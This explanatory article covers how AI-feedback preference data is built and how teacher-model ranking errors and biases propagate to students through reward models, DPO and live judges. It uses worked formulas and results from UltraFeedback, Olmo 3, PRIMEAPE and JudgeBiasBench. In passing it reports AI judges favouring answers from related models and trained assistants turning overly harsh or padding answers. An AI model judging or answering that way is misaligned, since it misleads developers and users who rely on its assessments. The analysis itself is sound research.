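# Preference-data quality in AI feedback: how a teacher model's ranking errors and biases reach the student

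## How does a teacher model's ranking become a student's behaviour?

Developers build a conversational language model in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a model that can continue almost any passage. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example answers, so that it responds to a request instead of merely continuing it. Preference training usually comes next and uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Training on many such pairs makes the model more likely to write answers like the chosen ones.

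In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. In AI feedback, or RLAIF, another language model does this, which we call the teacher (many papers say "judge"). The model in training is the student. The answers come from a generator, which may be the student or another model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that machine comparisons cost less than a tenth of what human annotation costs. But training on these comparisons relies on the teacher's rankings rather than a direct measure of quality, so a wrong ranking pushes the student towards the worse answer.

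### One prompt, four answers

The UltraFeedback dataset shows each step of the process, and later projects have reused much of its design. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) gathered 63,967 prompts from six public collections. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker open models such as Alpaca-7B. They deliberately included several sizes of the same model family. If a small and a large LLaMA2 write in much the same style but differ in quality, a student is less likely to learn the style instead of the quality.

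GPT-4, the teacher, received all four answers to a prompt together, along with a written standard for each grade. It scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a reason for its scores.

In an invented example, the prompt asks for a two-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Answer A is correct and two sentences long, and its four scores average 4.75. Answer B is correct but runs to a page, which lowers its instruction-following score, and it averages 4.0. Answer C is short and claims that the sky reflects the sea. It scores 5, 1, 2 and 2, an average of 2.5. Answer D is long and muddled, and scores 2, 2, 3 and 2, an average of 2.25. Ranking the answers by average gives six preference pairs, from "A over B" to "C over D". The last pair would reverse if C lost one point and D gained one.

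Six pairs for each of 63,967 prompts would make 383,802 pairs. Cui and colleagues count 340,025, presumably because equal scores yield no pair. Other projects pair only the best and worst answers to each prompt. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the student writes eight answers to each prompt and the judge scores each one twice. The pipeline keeps a pair only if the two answers' average scores differ by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

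The choice of pairs can matter more than the choice of teacher. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, describes an attempt to modernise the UltraFeedback recipe with a newer judge, GPT-4.1, and newer generators. Students trained on the new data averaged 55.4 on a set of benchmarks, against 55.5 with the old data. The team suspected that the new generators were all too good, so the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. When they made sure that every set of answers included some from weak models, and always used the worst answer as the rejected one, the average rose to 57.4.

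### Through a reward model

There are three routes from the teacher's rankings to the student. The oldest passes through a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. To fit one, developers need an assumption that links numbers to choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2)=\sigma(r_1-r_2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

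Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to the same prompt $x$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their rewards $r(x,y)$, and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the answer with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change it.

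Fitting the reward model means choosing $r$ to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. Firmly contradicting a label therefore incurs a large penalty, which is the same whether the label is right or wrong.

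Reinforcement learning takes over from there. The student writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the student towards higher scores. A student that chased the score without limit would soon write text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where its numbers mean little. The usual objective therefore charges for distance:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

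The symbol $\pi(y\mid x)$ stands for the probability that the student gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$; the literature calls this the student's policy. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the SFT model from which training starts. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities have moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The problem has an exact solution:

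$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The ideal student takes the reference policy's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. $Z(x)$ only rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Dividing this formula for one answer by the same formula for another cancels $Z$, so the student's odds between the two answers equal the reference odds times $\exp((r_1-r_2)/\beta)$. Under Bradley–Terry, $\exp(r_1-r_2)$ is the teacher's odds between them. The student's odds are therefore the reference odds multiplied by the teacher's odds to the power $1/\beta$.

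Suppose the teacher prefers A to B 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and the reference model is equally likely to write either. When choosing between these two, the ideal student writes A 60% of the time with $\beta=1$. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds become $1.5^{10}$, about 58 to 1, and it writes A 98% of the time. The preference is amplified in the same way if it was a mistake. Real training stops short of this optimum because it runs for a limited number of steps and a network cannot set the probability of each answer separately, so the formula shows the direction of the change but does not forecast its size.

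Cui and colleagues took this route, fitting a reward model to UltraFeedback and existing public preference datasets. They then trained a 13-billion-parameter chat model against it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. As judged by GPT-4, the student's average win rate against rival models on three benchmarks rose from 52.9% to 69.7%.

GPT-4 had also supplied the UltraFeedback scores, so its judgements of the trained models needed a human check. On 266 comparisons where human annotators reached a majority, they gave the models an average win rate of 64.3%, close to GPT-4's 67.3%. The differences were larger on individual benchmarks. The human win rate was 46.3% on one benchmark, where GPT-4's was 61.0%, and 68.1% on another, where GPT-4's was 57.1%.

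### Directly from the pairs

Rafailov and colleagues observed that the formula for the ideal student also works backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. That leaves a loss that contains no reward model at all, and this is direct preference optimization (DPO):

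$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)\big],\qquad \hat r_i=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser), the index $i$ stands for either of them, and $\pi_\theta$ is the student with its adjustable weights $\theta$. The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over all the pairs in the dataset. The logarithm in $\hat r_i$ is positive if the student is more likely than the reference model to write that answer and negative if it is less likely. Multiplied by $\beta$, this logarithm serves as a reward. Developers can minimise this loss on a fixed file of pairs, without having the student write anything during training.

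Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update for each pair is weighted by $\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$, where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards, as just described, of the chosen and rejected answers. At the start of training the student is identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 when the chosen answer's implicit reward is 2 higher than the rejected answer's, and rises to 0.88 when it is 2 lower.

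With correct labels this is sensible, because training focuses on the pairs that the student still gets wrong. But a reversed pair pushes the student away from the true order more strongly as the student learns that order from the other pairs.

Rafailov and colleagues wrote for human labels, but their derivation does not depend on who supplies the labels. As Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, replacing human labels with AI labels keeps the same loss but changes its target from $g$, the probability that a person prefers the first answer, to $\tilde g$, the probability that the AI judge does. Where the two differ, a larger AI-labelled dataset brings the student closer to the judge's preferences but no closer to people's.

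Olmo 3 is a recent example of DPO on AI feedback. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes three sets of pairs in its data. In 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 open models. Another 125,000 pairs used no judge and took the chosen answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on the assumption that the large model writes better. A further 10,000 pairs covered multi-turn conversations. According to *Olmo 3*, combining the judged and size-based pairs gave a benchmark average of 60.4, compared with 57.4 and 57.6 when they were used separately.

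### Against a live judge

A reward model learns from answers collected before the student's reinforcement learning begins. As the student changes, its answers look less like those, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Lee and colleagues call this staleness. Their method, direct RLAIF, addresses this by dropping the reward model and having the teacher rate each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. They average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the teacher assigns to it, so 60% on a seven and 40% on an eight gives 7.4. They then rescale this average and use it as the reward.

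*RLAIF vs. RLHF* trained a student to summarise Reddit posts using the teacher's scores directly as the reward. The teacher was no larger than the student. Human evaluators preferred the resulting student to the SFT model 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the same teacher's preferences were first used to train a reward model.

In the reinforcement learning stage of *Olmo 3*, a copy of Qwen3 32B scores each answer to an open-ended chat prompt between 0 and 1. The student writes a group of answers to each prompt, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) trains it using each answer's score minus the group's average. An answer that scores 0.8 in a group averaging 0.6 is reinforced with a weight of +0.2. General chat made up about a fifth of the reasoning model's prompts. Most of the others were mathematics, code and precise instructions, whose answers a program can check.

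The Olmo team also removed the $\beta$ term from the objective and reported no harm. Without that term, the formula for the ideal student no longer describes where training would settle. The cap on each update, the mixture of tasks and the length of the run restrain the student instead.

NVIDIA uses a live judge that compares answers with one another. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the student writes 16 answers to a prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 judgements, so the developers arrange the answers in a ring and the judge compares each with the next, which takes 16. Each answer therefore comes first in one comparison and second in another, and its reward is the average of its two scores. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes the same kind of judge but has it compare every pair.

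NVIDIA classifies this stage as human feedback, although a model gives every score during the student's training. Human preferences were used one step earlier, to train that model. Readers therefore can't assume from the label "RLHF" in a model report that people ranked the student's answers.

The same judge can serve more than one route. The judge in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* labels pairs of answers for DPO in some experiments and, in others, scores answers the student generates during GRPO training. It works from a rubric, a list of criteria for the task. *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies rubrics and pairwise preferences as the two dominant kinds of supervision for tasks whose answers can't be checked mechanically.

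### Where the method came from, and how well it worked

The term "RL from AI feedback" dates from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022). Researchers at Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. A model first criticised and rewrote its own answers using written principles, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour.

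A feedback model received the conversation, one of 16 principles drawn at random, and the two answers as options (A) and (B). The probabilities it gave to the two letters became the label. A reward model learned from these labels and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then trained the student to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistants more harmless than assistants trained on human feedback. With too much training, however, the assistants became overly harsh or told people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to almost any hostile prompt.

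Since that reward model mixed human and machine labels, the experiment could not say how machine labels do by themselves. Lee and colleagues ran the direct comparison. They trained students through a reward model twice, once on human labels and once on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google model much bigger than the students, and human evaluators judged the results:

| Human evaluation | AI labels | Human labels | SFT only |
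|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate over the SFT model | 71% | 73% | – |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate over the SFT model | 63% | 64% | – |
| Harmless dialogue: share of harmless answers | 88% | 76% | 64% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. In head-to-head comparisons, students trained on AI labels beat those trained on human labels 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue, which is also not significantly different from a tie. Both groups wrote longer answers than the SFT model, which can sway evaluators, but they still beat it after a correction for length. Students whose teacher was no larger than themselves still beat the SFT model on 68% of summaries.

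These are strong results for a teacher that disagreed with human raters on a fifth or more of the pairs. However, they come from three tasks and small student models from 2023, and finding no difference doesn't prove that there is none. Lee and colleagues also trained two students that differed only in how well the teacher's labels matched human ones. The student with the better-matched labels won significantly more often. As the researchers note, two students are too few to plot a curve relating label quality to performance, but the result fits the mathematics, which implies that label quality affects the student.

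### Three ways for a teacher to be wrong

The simplest fault is random error, where the teacher marks the worse answer as chosen and nothing about the answers predicts when this will happen. In the invented example, GPT-4 might score answers C and D slightly differently on a second run and reverse their order. Cui and colleagues put all four answers into one request partly to reduce this variation. The flip rate, $\varepsilon$, is the share of pairs with a reversed label, so at $\varepsilon=0.1$ one pair in ten is mislabelled.

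Systematic bias means that the errors consistently favour some feature, whatever the quality of the answer. Length is the standard example. *Olmo 3* reports that its GPT judge tended to prefer longer answers. In a fifth of the pairs it judged, the chosen answer was more than 538 tokens (word fragments) longer than the rejected one, and students trained on such data became markedly more long-winded. The team therefore limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat data.

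Whether an error is random or systematic can depend on how developers prepare the data. Some teachers favour whichever answer comes first. This biases the rankings towards one generator if its answers always come first, but produces errors unrelated to the answers' content if the order is random.

A teacher is overconfident if its preferences are correct less often than its confidence implies. If it is calibrated, the preferences it assigns 75% confidence are correct three times in four. Suppose a teacher assigns 99% confidence to preferences that are correct 75% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, 99% confidence corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6, while 75% would justify a gap of 1.1.

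Bai and colleagues had the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. It usually settled on one option in its written reasoning, so the probabilities it then gave as labels were close to 0 or 1. They limited the labels to between 40% and 60%, because without that limit the student learned to give more extreme responses.

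## How often are teacher rankings wrong, and in what ways?

Whether a teacher's label is wrong depends on the standard, and researchers use several. They can sometimes check a sum or a piece of code against a correct answer. Most requests have no such answer, so researchers compare the label with the judgment of one person, a majority of several people, or an expert. People often disagree about which answer is better, so even a faultless teacher would contradict some of them.

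### Agreement with people

Cui and colleagues had three students each judge 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed, and compared their verdicts with GPT-4's. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, while the students agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the three 68.6% of the time. Guessing at random among the three possible verdicts would give 33% agreement. Only 100 of the pairs came from UltraFeedback, so the figures are better evidence about GPT-4 as a judge than about that dataset.

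The team also asked an expert to work out the correct answers to the reasoning questions. Judged by those answers, their trained student's wins, ties and losses were close to those recorded by human annotators. GPT-4 recorded fewer ties and more losses, so it probably underrated the student on mathematics, logic and code.

Lee and colleagues used pairs without ties, so guessing would match the human label 50% of the time. With the best prompts, PaLM 2 Large matched it on 78% of summaries, 69% of helpful dialogues and 72% of harmless ones. Smaller versions matched it on 74% and 63% of summaries. The researchers compare the 78% with an estimate that people agree with each other on 73% to 77% of pairs in the same summary dataset. This comparison probably favors the teacher, because the researchers tested the model only on pairs where the human annotator was highly confident.

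The rate of disagreement with people is not the flip rate $\varepsilon$, because some of the mistakes are the people's. Suppose that every pair has a better answer, that a person picks it with probability $h$ and the teacher with probability $t$, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree})=th+(1-t)(1-h)$$

If two equally good annotators agree on 75% of pairs, then by the formula each is right on 85%. A teacher that also agrees with each of them on 75% of pairs is right on 85% as well, so its flip rate is 15%, even though it contradicts each annotator on 25%. But if the annotators and the teacher are all swayed by something like length, their shared mistakes count as agreement, and the true flip rate is higher than the formula implies.

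Ties explain much of the remaining disagreement. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared five judges' verdicts with human verdicts on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a public set of chat comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people on 66% of the pairs and disagreed on 136. People called 97 pairs ties, while Gemini called only 12, so at least 85 of the disagreements were on pairs that people had called ties. That leaves at most 51 disagreements on the 303 pairs where people had a preference, or 17% of those pairs. When the teacher picks a winner in a tied pair, it isn't reversing a correct label, but if the pair stays in the dataset, the student still learns from whatever made the teacher pick a side.

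Soumik also tested the judges on 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other has some superficial appeal. With a plain prompt, the judges were right on 67% to 84% of pairs. LLMBar's pairs are designed to mislead, so ordinary preference data should contain fewer such errors.

Researchers usually have to use another model to check the rankings in a whole dataset. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) scored five open preference datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the reward model gave the chosen answer the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. One of the four, HelpSteer, uses human ratings, so the problem isn't confined to AI labels. The reward model also makes mistakes, so the other 20% to 30% of pairs are not necessarily mislabelled. It agreed more often with the labels in the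 fifth dataset, which consists of code, perhaps because syntax errors and missing features are easy to spot.

### Position

Lee and colleagues showed three sizes of PaLM 2 each pair of summaries twice, reversing the order the second time. The large model chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, in 18% of pairs, compared with 21% for the small model and 56% for the extra-small model. The direction of this bias differed even within the one model family. In these inconsistent pairs, the large model favored the first position 94% of the time, while the small and extra-small models favored the second 91% and 99% of the time.

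Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether newer judges still have position bias. Soumik found a bias of at most 0.04 in all five judges and called it negligible. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found an average of +0.14 across twelve judges. On both scales, +1 means the judge always picks the response shown first, −1 means it always picks the second, and 0 means it has no overall lean. The PaLM 2 results would be about +0.16, −0.17 and −0.55 on these scales.

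Soumik gave the judges two identical answers and allowed ties. A judge that notices they are identical will call a tie, however it behaves when answers differ. Mikhailov and colleagues instead used PRIMEAPE's 2,205 pairs of real, differing answers to 243 instructions in seven languages, and showed each pair in both orders.

The choice of judges also affects the results. The PRIMEAPE average includes small models with a strong lean, such as Qwen2.5-7B at +0.48. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored close to zero in both tests. Llama 3.3 70B, also in both tests, scored at most 0.04 on identical answers but +0.19 on real ones. The prompts and languages also differed, but the use of identical answers is the most likely reason for its low score in Soumik's test.

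Some of Soumik's other results support this reading. In one experiment, each judge saw the MT-Bench pairs in both orders, and Soumik recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts differed. The share of ties rose from 4% to 17% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o. Soumik calls this position sensitivity and distinguishes it from a bias towards one slot. A judge can be highly sensitive to position with almost no bias towards either slot. In PRIMEAPE, DeepSeek-V3 had a position score of +0.01 but changed 22% of its verdicts when the order changed.

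Sensitivity to order is a problem for training data even when a judge favours neither slot overall. On average, the PRIMEAPE judges chose the same slot in both orders in 19% of comparisons (the first slot in 15% and the second in 4%). If developers show each pair once, in random order, the labels for that 19% are effectively random, which alone could reverse nearly one label in ten. Lee and colleagues avoided this by asking for each preference in both orders and averaging the results, which doubles the number of judgements.

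### Formatting

To measure style bias, Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the same content for each of 50 questions in plain prose and in Markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. The judges compared each pair in both orders. Since the content was the same, the correct verdict was a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose.

A similar test for length paired a short answer with a version about 2.8 times as long that added elaboration but no new facts. The table shows both scores and the results of a comparison with human readers on 30 of the formatting pairs.

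| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter | Chose Markdown (30 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 53% |
| Two human annotators | – | – | 57% |

Markdown can make an answer easier to read, and preferring it would then be reasonable. For comparison, two people, one of them Soumik, chose which version they would rather read and use. They picked Markdown 57% of the time and agreed with each other on 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. Four of the five judges picked Markdown much more often than the two people did.

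This check is very small. Soumik puts the margin of error on the human figure at about 13 percentage points, which may be too narrow because it treats 60 choices by two people as independent. The Gemini models are far outside that margin, but Llama, at 73%, is just above its upper end of 70%.

The preference for Markdown also varied by subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose Markdown every time on mathematics questions. On creative writing, Gemini's score fell to +0.25 and Claude's to zero, while GPT-4o favoured prose (−0.45). The judges may therefore have learned that structure suits technical answers and preferred it even where it added nothing. A student trained on such labels could pick up the same habit, and would probably overuse lists more in technical answers than in stories.

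### Length

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o did not prefer padded answers in Soumik's test, although the result depended on the prompt. When Soumik asked GPT-4o to reason step by step before judging, its score rose from −0.04 to +0.26. All five judges also favoured longer answers when the length was useful. They chose a full answer over a copy cut to about 40% of its length in at least 88% of cases.

Because real answers differ in both length and content, PRIMEAPE compares judges with people on the same pairs. An annotator compared the two answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and could call a tie on any of them. On average, people favoured the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons and the judges in 64.9%. Ten of the twelve judges favoured it more often than people did, by as much as 11 points for GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4, which had slightly favoured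 answers without padding, chose the longer answer 6.6 points more often than people did on these pairs.

The judges' bias toward longer answers depends on how much the lengths differ. When rating overall quality, judges and people chose the longer answer about equally often if the lengths were within 25% of each other. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges chose it 9.1 points more often than people did. This bias would therefore affect rankings most when a strong model that writes at length is paired with a weak one that writes briefly.

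When the annotator saw no difference but the judge picked a winner, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 54% in Yoruba to 79% in Spanish. For truthfulness, where annotators called 72% of pairs ties, the figure was 69.4%. This is a concern for datasets like UltraFeedback, in which the teacher scores truthfulness separately. If two answers are equally truthful, any gap between their truthfulness scores must come from something else, possibly length.

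Only one annotator labelled each pair, though a second person reviewed the work, so another reader might have seen a real difference in some of the ties. The longer answer may also have contained something useful that the annotator missed. Mikhailov and colleagues therefore describe the result as a greater preference for longer answers than people have, and do not claim to have isolated the effect of length.

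### Changing one feature at a time

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, try to isolate such effects with a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench, which separates bias from plain error. They call a judge biased if changing an irrelevant feature systematically changes its verdicts while the quality of the answers stays the same. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made a plain error, since the mistake doesn't show that it favors any particular feature.

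The test for each of the 12 biases starts with 500 pairs of answers that people have already ranked. For the seven biases about style, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrites both answers, removing the feature being tested from the better answer and adding it to the worse one, while changing as little else as possible. In the test for authority, for instance, the worse answer might cite an impressive-sounding book to support a false claim.

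The researchers test for other biases without rewriting the answers. For position bias, they put the worse answer first. For bandwagon bias, they add a statement that most people prefer the worse answer. For gender and race bias, they add a phrase such as "I am a woman" to the start of the better answer.

Rewriting can accidentally make the worse answer better. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore judges the altered pairs again, and the researchers keep only those where it still agrees with the original human ranking. Between 291 and 397 of the 500 pairs survive for each bias that goes through this filter. The score counts only verdicts that were correct before the change:

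$$\text{bias sensitivity}=\frac{\text{verdicts correct before the change and wrong after it}}{\text{verdicts correct before the change}}$$

Counting only reversals of correct verdicts keeps a judge's existing mistakes out of the score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest overall sensitivity of the 18 judges, at 10.2%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 35.2%. Attractive formatting reversed 22% of Claude's correct verdicts, while added length reversed 11% and false authority reversed 3%. Added length reversed 66% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts.

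Accuracy on unaltered pairs was a poor predictor of these scores. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B each ranked about 83% of those pairs correctly, but one had a sensitivity of 11.4% and the other 23.3%, so accuracy alone would not have shown which was more robust.

The filter removes pairs in which the added feature misled Gemini 2.5 Pro, and those pairs are likely to mislead other judges too. The remaining pairs may therefore understate how often a bias changes a verdict.

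### Which errors lean one way

In JudgeBiasBench, a judge's verdict may change because of the added feature or for no clear reason, so Zhou and colleagues counted changes in both directions. If the feature biases a judge in its favor, many verdicts should go from right to wrong and few from wrong to right. GPT-3.5 Turbo fits this pattern, with 1,087 verdicts going from right to wrong and 118 the other way. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the counts were closer, at 384 and 291.

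The researchers take the difference as evidence of systematic bias in almost every judge, and for Claude it is still statistically significant. But Claude's net loss is only 93 verdicts out of 4,504 pairs, so much of its 10.2% looks like inconsistency. For the more robust of the two reward models, the counts were 288 and 243, a difference that chance could explain. However, these totals combine different biases, so a judge that liked one feature and disliked another could produce similar numbers.

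Shuffling the order of the answers turns position bias into random error, but it doesn't remove biases based on length or formatting, because an answer keeps those features in any position.

Different judges also make the same errors, which is another sign that the errors aren't random. The five best judges in PRIMEAPE were wrong on 38% of comparisons on average. When one of them was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time. In 8.9% of comparisons, all five agreed on a verdict that the annotator rejected, and in more than half of those they picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie.

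Judges' errors should overlap somewhat, because some pairs are harder than others and some of the apparent errors will be the human annotator's mistakes. But the judges also agreed with one another more than with people, which suggests that they have similar preferences. Judges also tend to favour answers from related models, and shuffling the order of the answers doesn't remove this bias because it depends on the answer itself.

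The difference matters for training because two datasets with the same flip rate can produce different reward models. Suppose the longer answer is truly better in 500 of 1,000 pairs, and 100 labels are reversed. If the reversals are random, about 50 favour the longer answer and 50 the shorter one, so the longer answer is still preferred in about 500 pairs. If all 100 favour the longer answer, it is preferred in 600. Both datasets are 90% accurate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model whose only input is which answer is longer would learn no preference from the first dataset, but would learn to give the longer answer an extra $\log(600/400)\approx 0.41$ points of reward from the second.

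## How much random error can a student absorb?

Suppose a teacher makes only random errors and reverses each label with probability $\varepsilon$. Let $p$ be the probability that answer A would beat answer B without these reversals. A can then end up as the chosen answer in two ways. Either it would have won anyway and the teacher left the label alone, or it would have lost and the teacher reversed the label. Adding the two probabilities gives

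$$\tilde p=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

With $p=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, A wins 74% of the time instead of 90%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, so the fitted gap falls from $\log(0.9/0.1)\approx 2.2$ to $\log(0.74/0.26)\approx 1.05$. It loses half its size but keeps its sign, and A still gets the higher reward. The same is true for any flip rate below one half, because

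$$\tilde p-\tfrac12=(1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

Random flips shrink large gaps the most. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, even a perfect answer wins only 80% of its comparisons, so no fitted gap can exceed $\log(0.8/0.2)\approx 1.39$. An answer that should win 99% of the time has a true gap of 4.6 but a fitted gap of 1.35, only slightly more than the fitted gap of 1.05 for an answer that should win 90% of the time. Random flips therefore blur the difference between good and excellent answers more than the difference between good and bad ones.

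The flipped labels also stop fitting the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose answer A is 2.2 points better than B, and B is 2.2 points better than C. After flipping, the gaps implied by the labels are 1.05 between A and B, 1.05 between B and C, but only 1.34 between A and C. No three rewards can produce all three gaps. If each pair is equally common, the best compromise keeps the answers in the right order, with about 0.82 between each one and the next.

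When two responses have similar rewards, randomly flipping a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels multiplies the reward difference implied by the labels by about $1-2\varepsilon$, which affects the ideal student like a higher $\beta$. Training with $\beta=0.06$ on labels with a 20% flip rate would produce roughly the same student as training with $\beta=0.1$ on clean labels.

### Why more labels can make up for it

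Real training uses a limited number of labels, so chance matters too. If $n$ pairs all teach the same lesson, such as that a correct explanation beats an incorrect one, the expected lead of right labels over wrong ones is $n(1-2\varepsilon)(2p-1)$, and chance shifts that lead by roughly $\sqrt n$. To keep the lead as large relative to this variation as it would be without random errors, developers need about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels.

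| Flip rate $\varepsilon$ | A 90% preference becomes | Fitted reward gap | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.20 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 66% | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 58% | 0.32 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 54% | 0.16 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the formula gives $\tilde p=0.5$ for every value of $p$. Excellent and terrible answers win equally often, so the labels contain no information about quality, however many there are. Above 0.5, the worse answer wins more often, so extra labels make the student more likely to learn the reversed ranking.

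The extra labels help only if their errors are independent of the earlier ones. A teacher that always gives the same verdict on the same pair will repeat its mistake every time it is asked, so developers usually need new pairs. More labels also can't correct a consistent bias.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the effect in students trained on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue. The students were T5-Large models with 770 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

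To tell which labels were wrong, the researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. The SFT model generated eight answers to each prompt, and the researchers grouped these answers at random into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with a chosen amount of error, trained the student on them with DPO, and counted how often the reward model scored the student's answers above the SFT model's.

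They produced errors in three ways:

- Random noise reverses every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise picks the better answer with probability $\sigma(\text{score gap}/\gamma)$, so most errors fall on pairs with similar scores. A larger $\gamma$ produces more errors.
- Gaussian noise adds a random amount, drawn from a bell curve, to each answer's score and then picks the higher total. This also puts most errors on close pairs.

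Below a flip rate of 0.3, each additional ten percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 0.4, another ten points of error could lower it by 20 to 30. Students still beat the SFT model more than half the time at a flip rate of 0.45. At 0.5, where the labels are random, they lost more often than they won, so preference training left them worse than the SFT model.

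Raising $\beta$ to keep the student closer to its starting point didn't reduce the damage, and sometimes increased it on summaries. This fits the algebra, since flipped labels already weaken the push towards better answers and a higher $\beta$ weakens it further.

At the same flip rate, the three kinds of noise did similar harm. Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate matters and the type doesn't, but their experiments support this only for errors without a consistent direction. In all three cases, the mistakes favour one answer or the other at random, so they largely cancel out across prompts, whereas mistakes that all favour longer answers add up.

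### A guarantee, under assumptions

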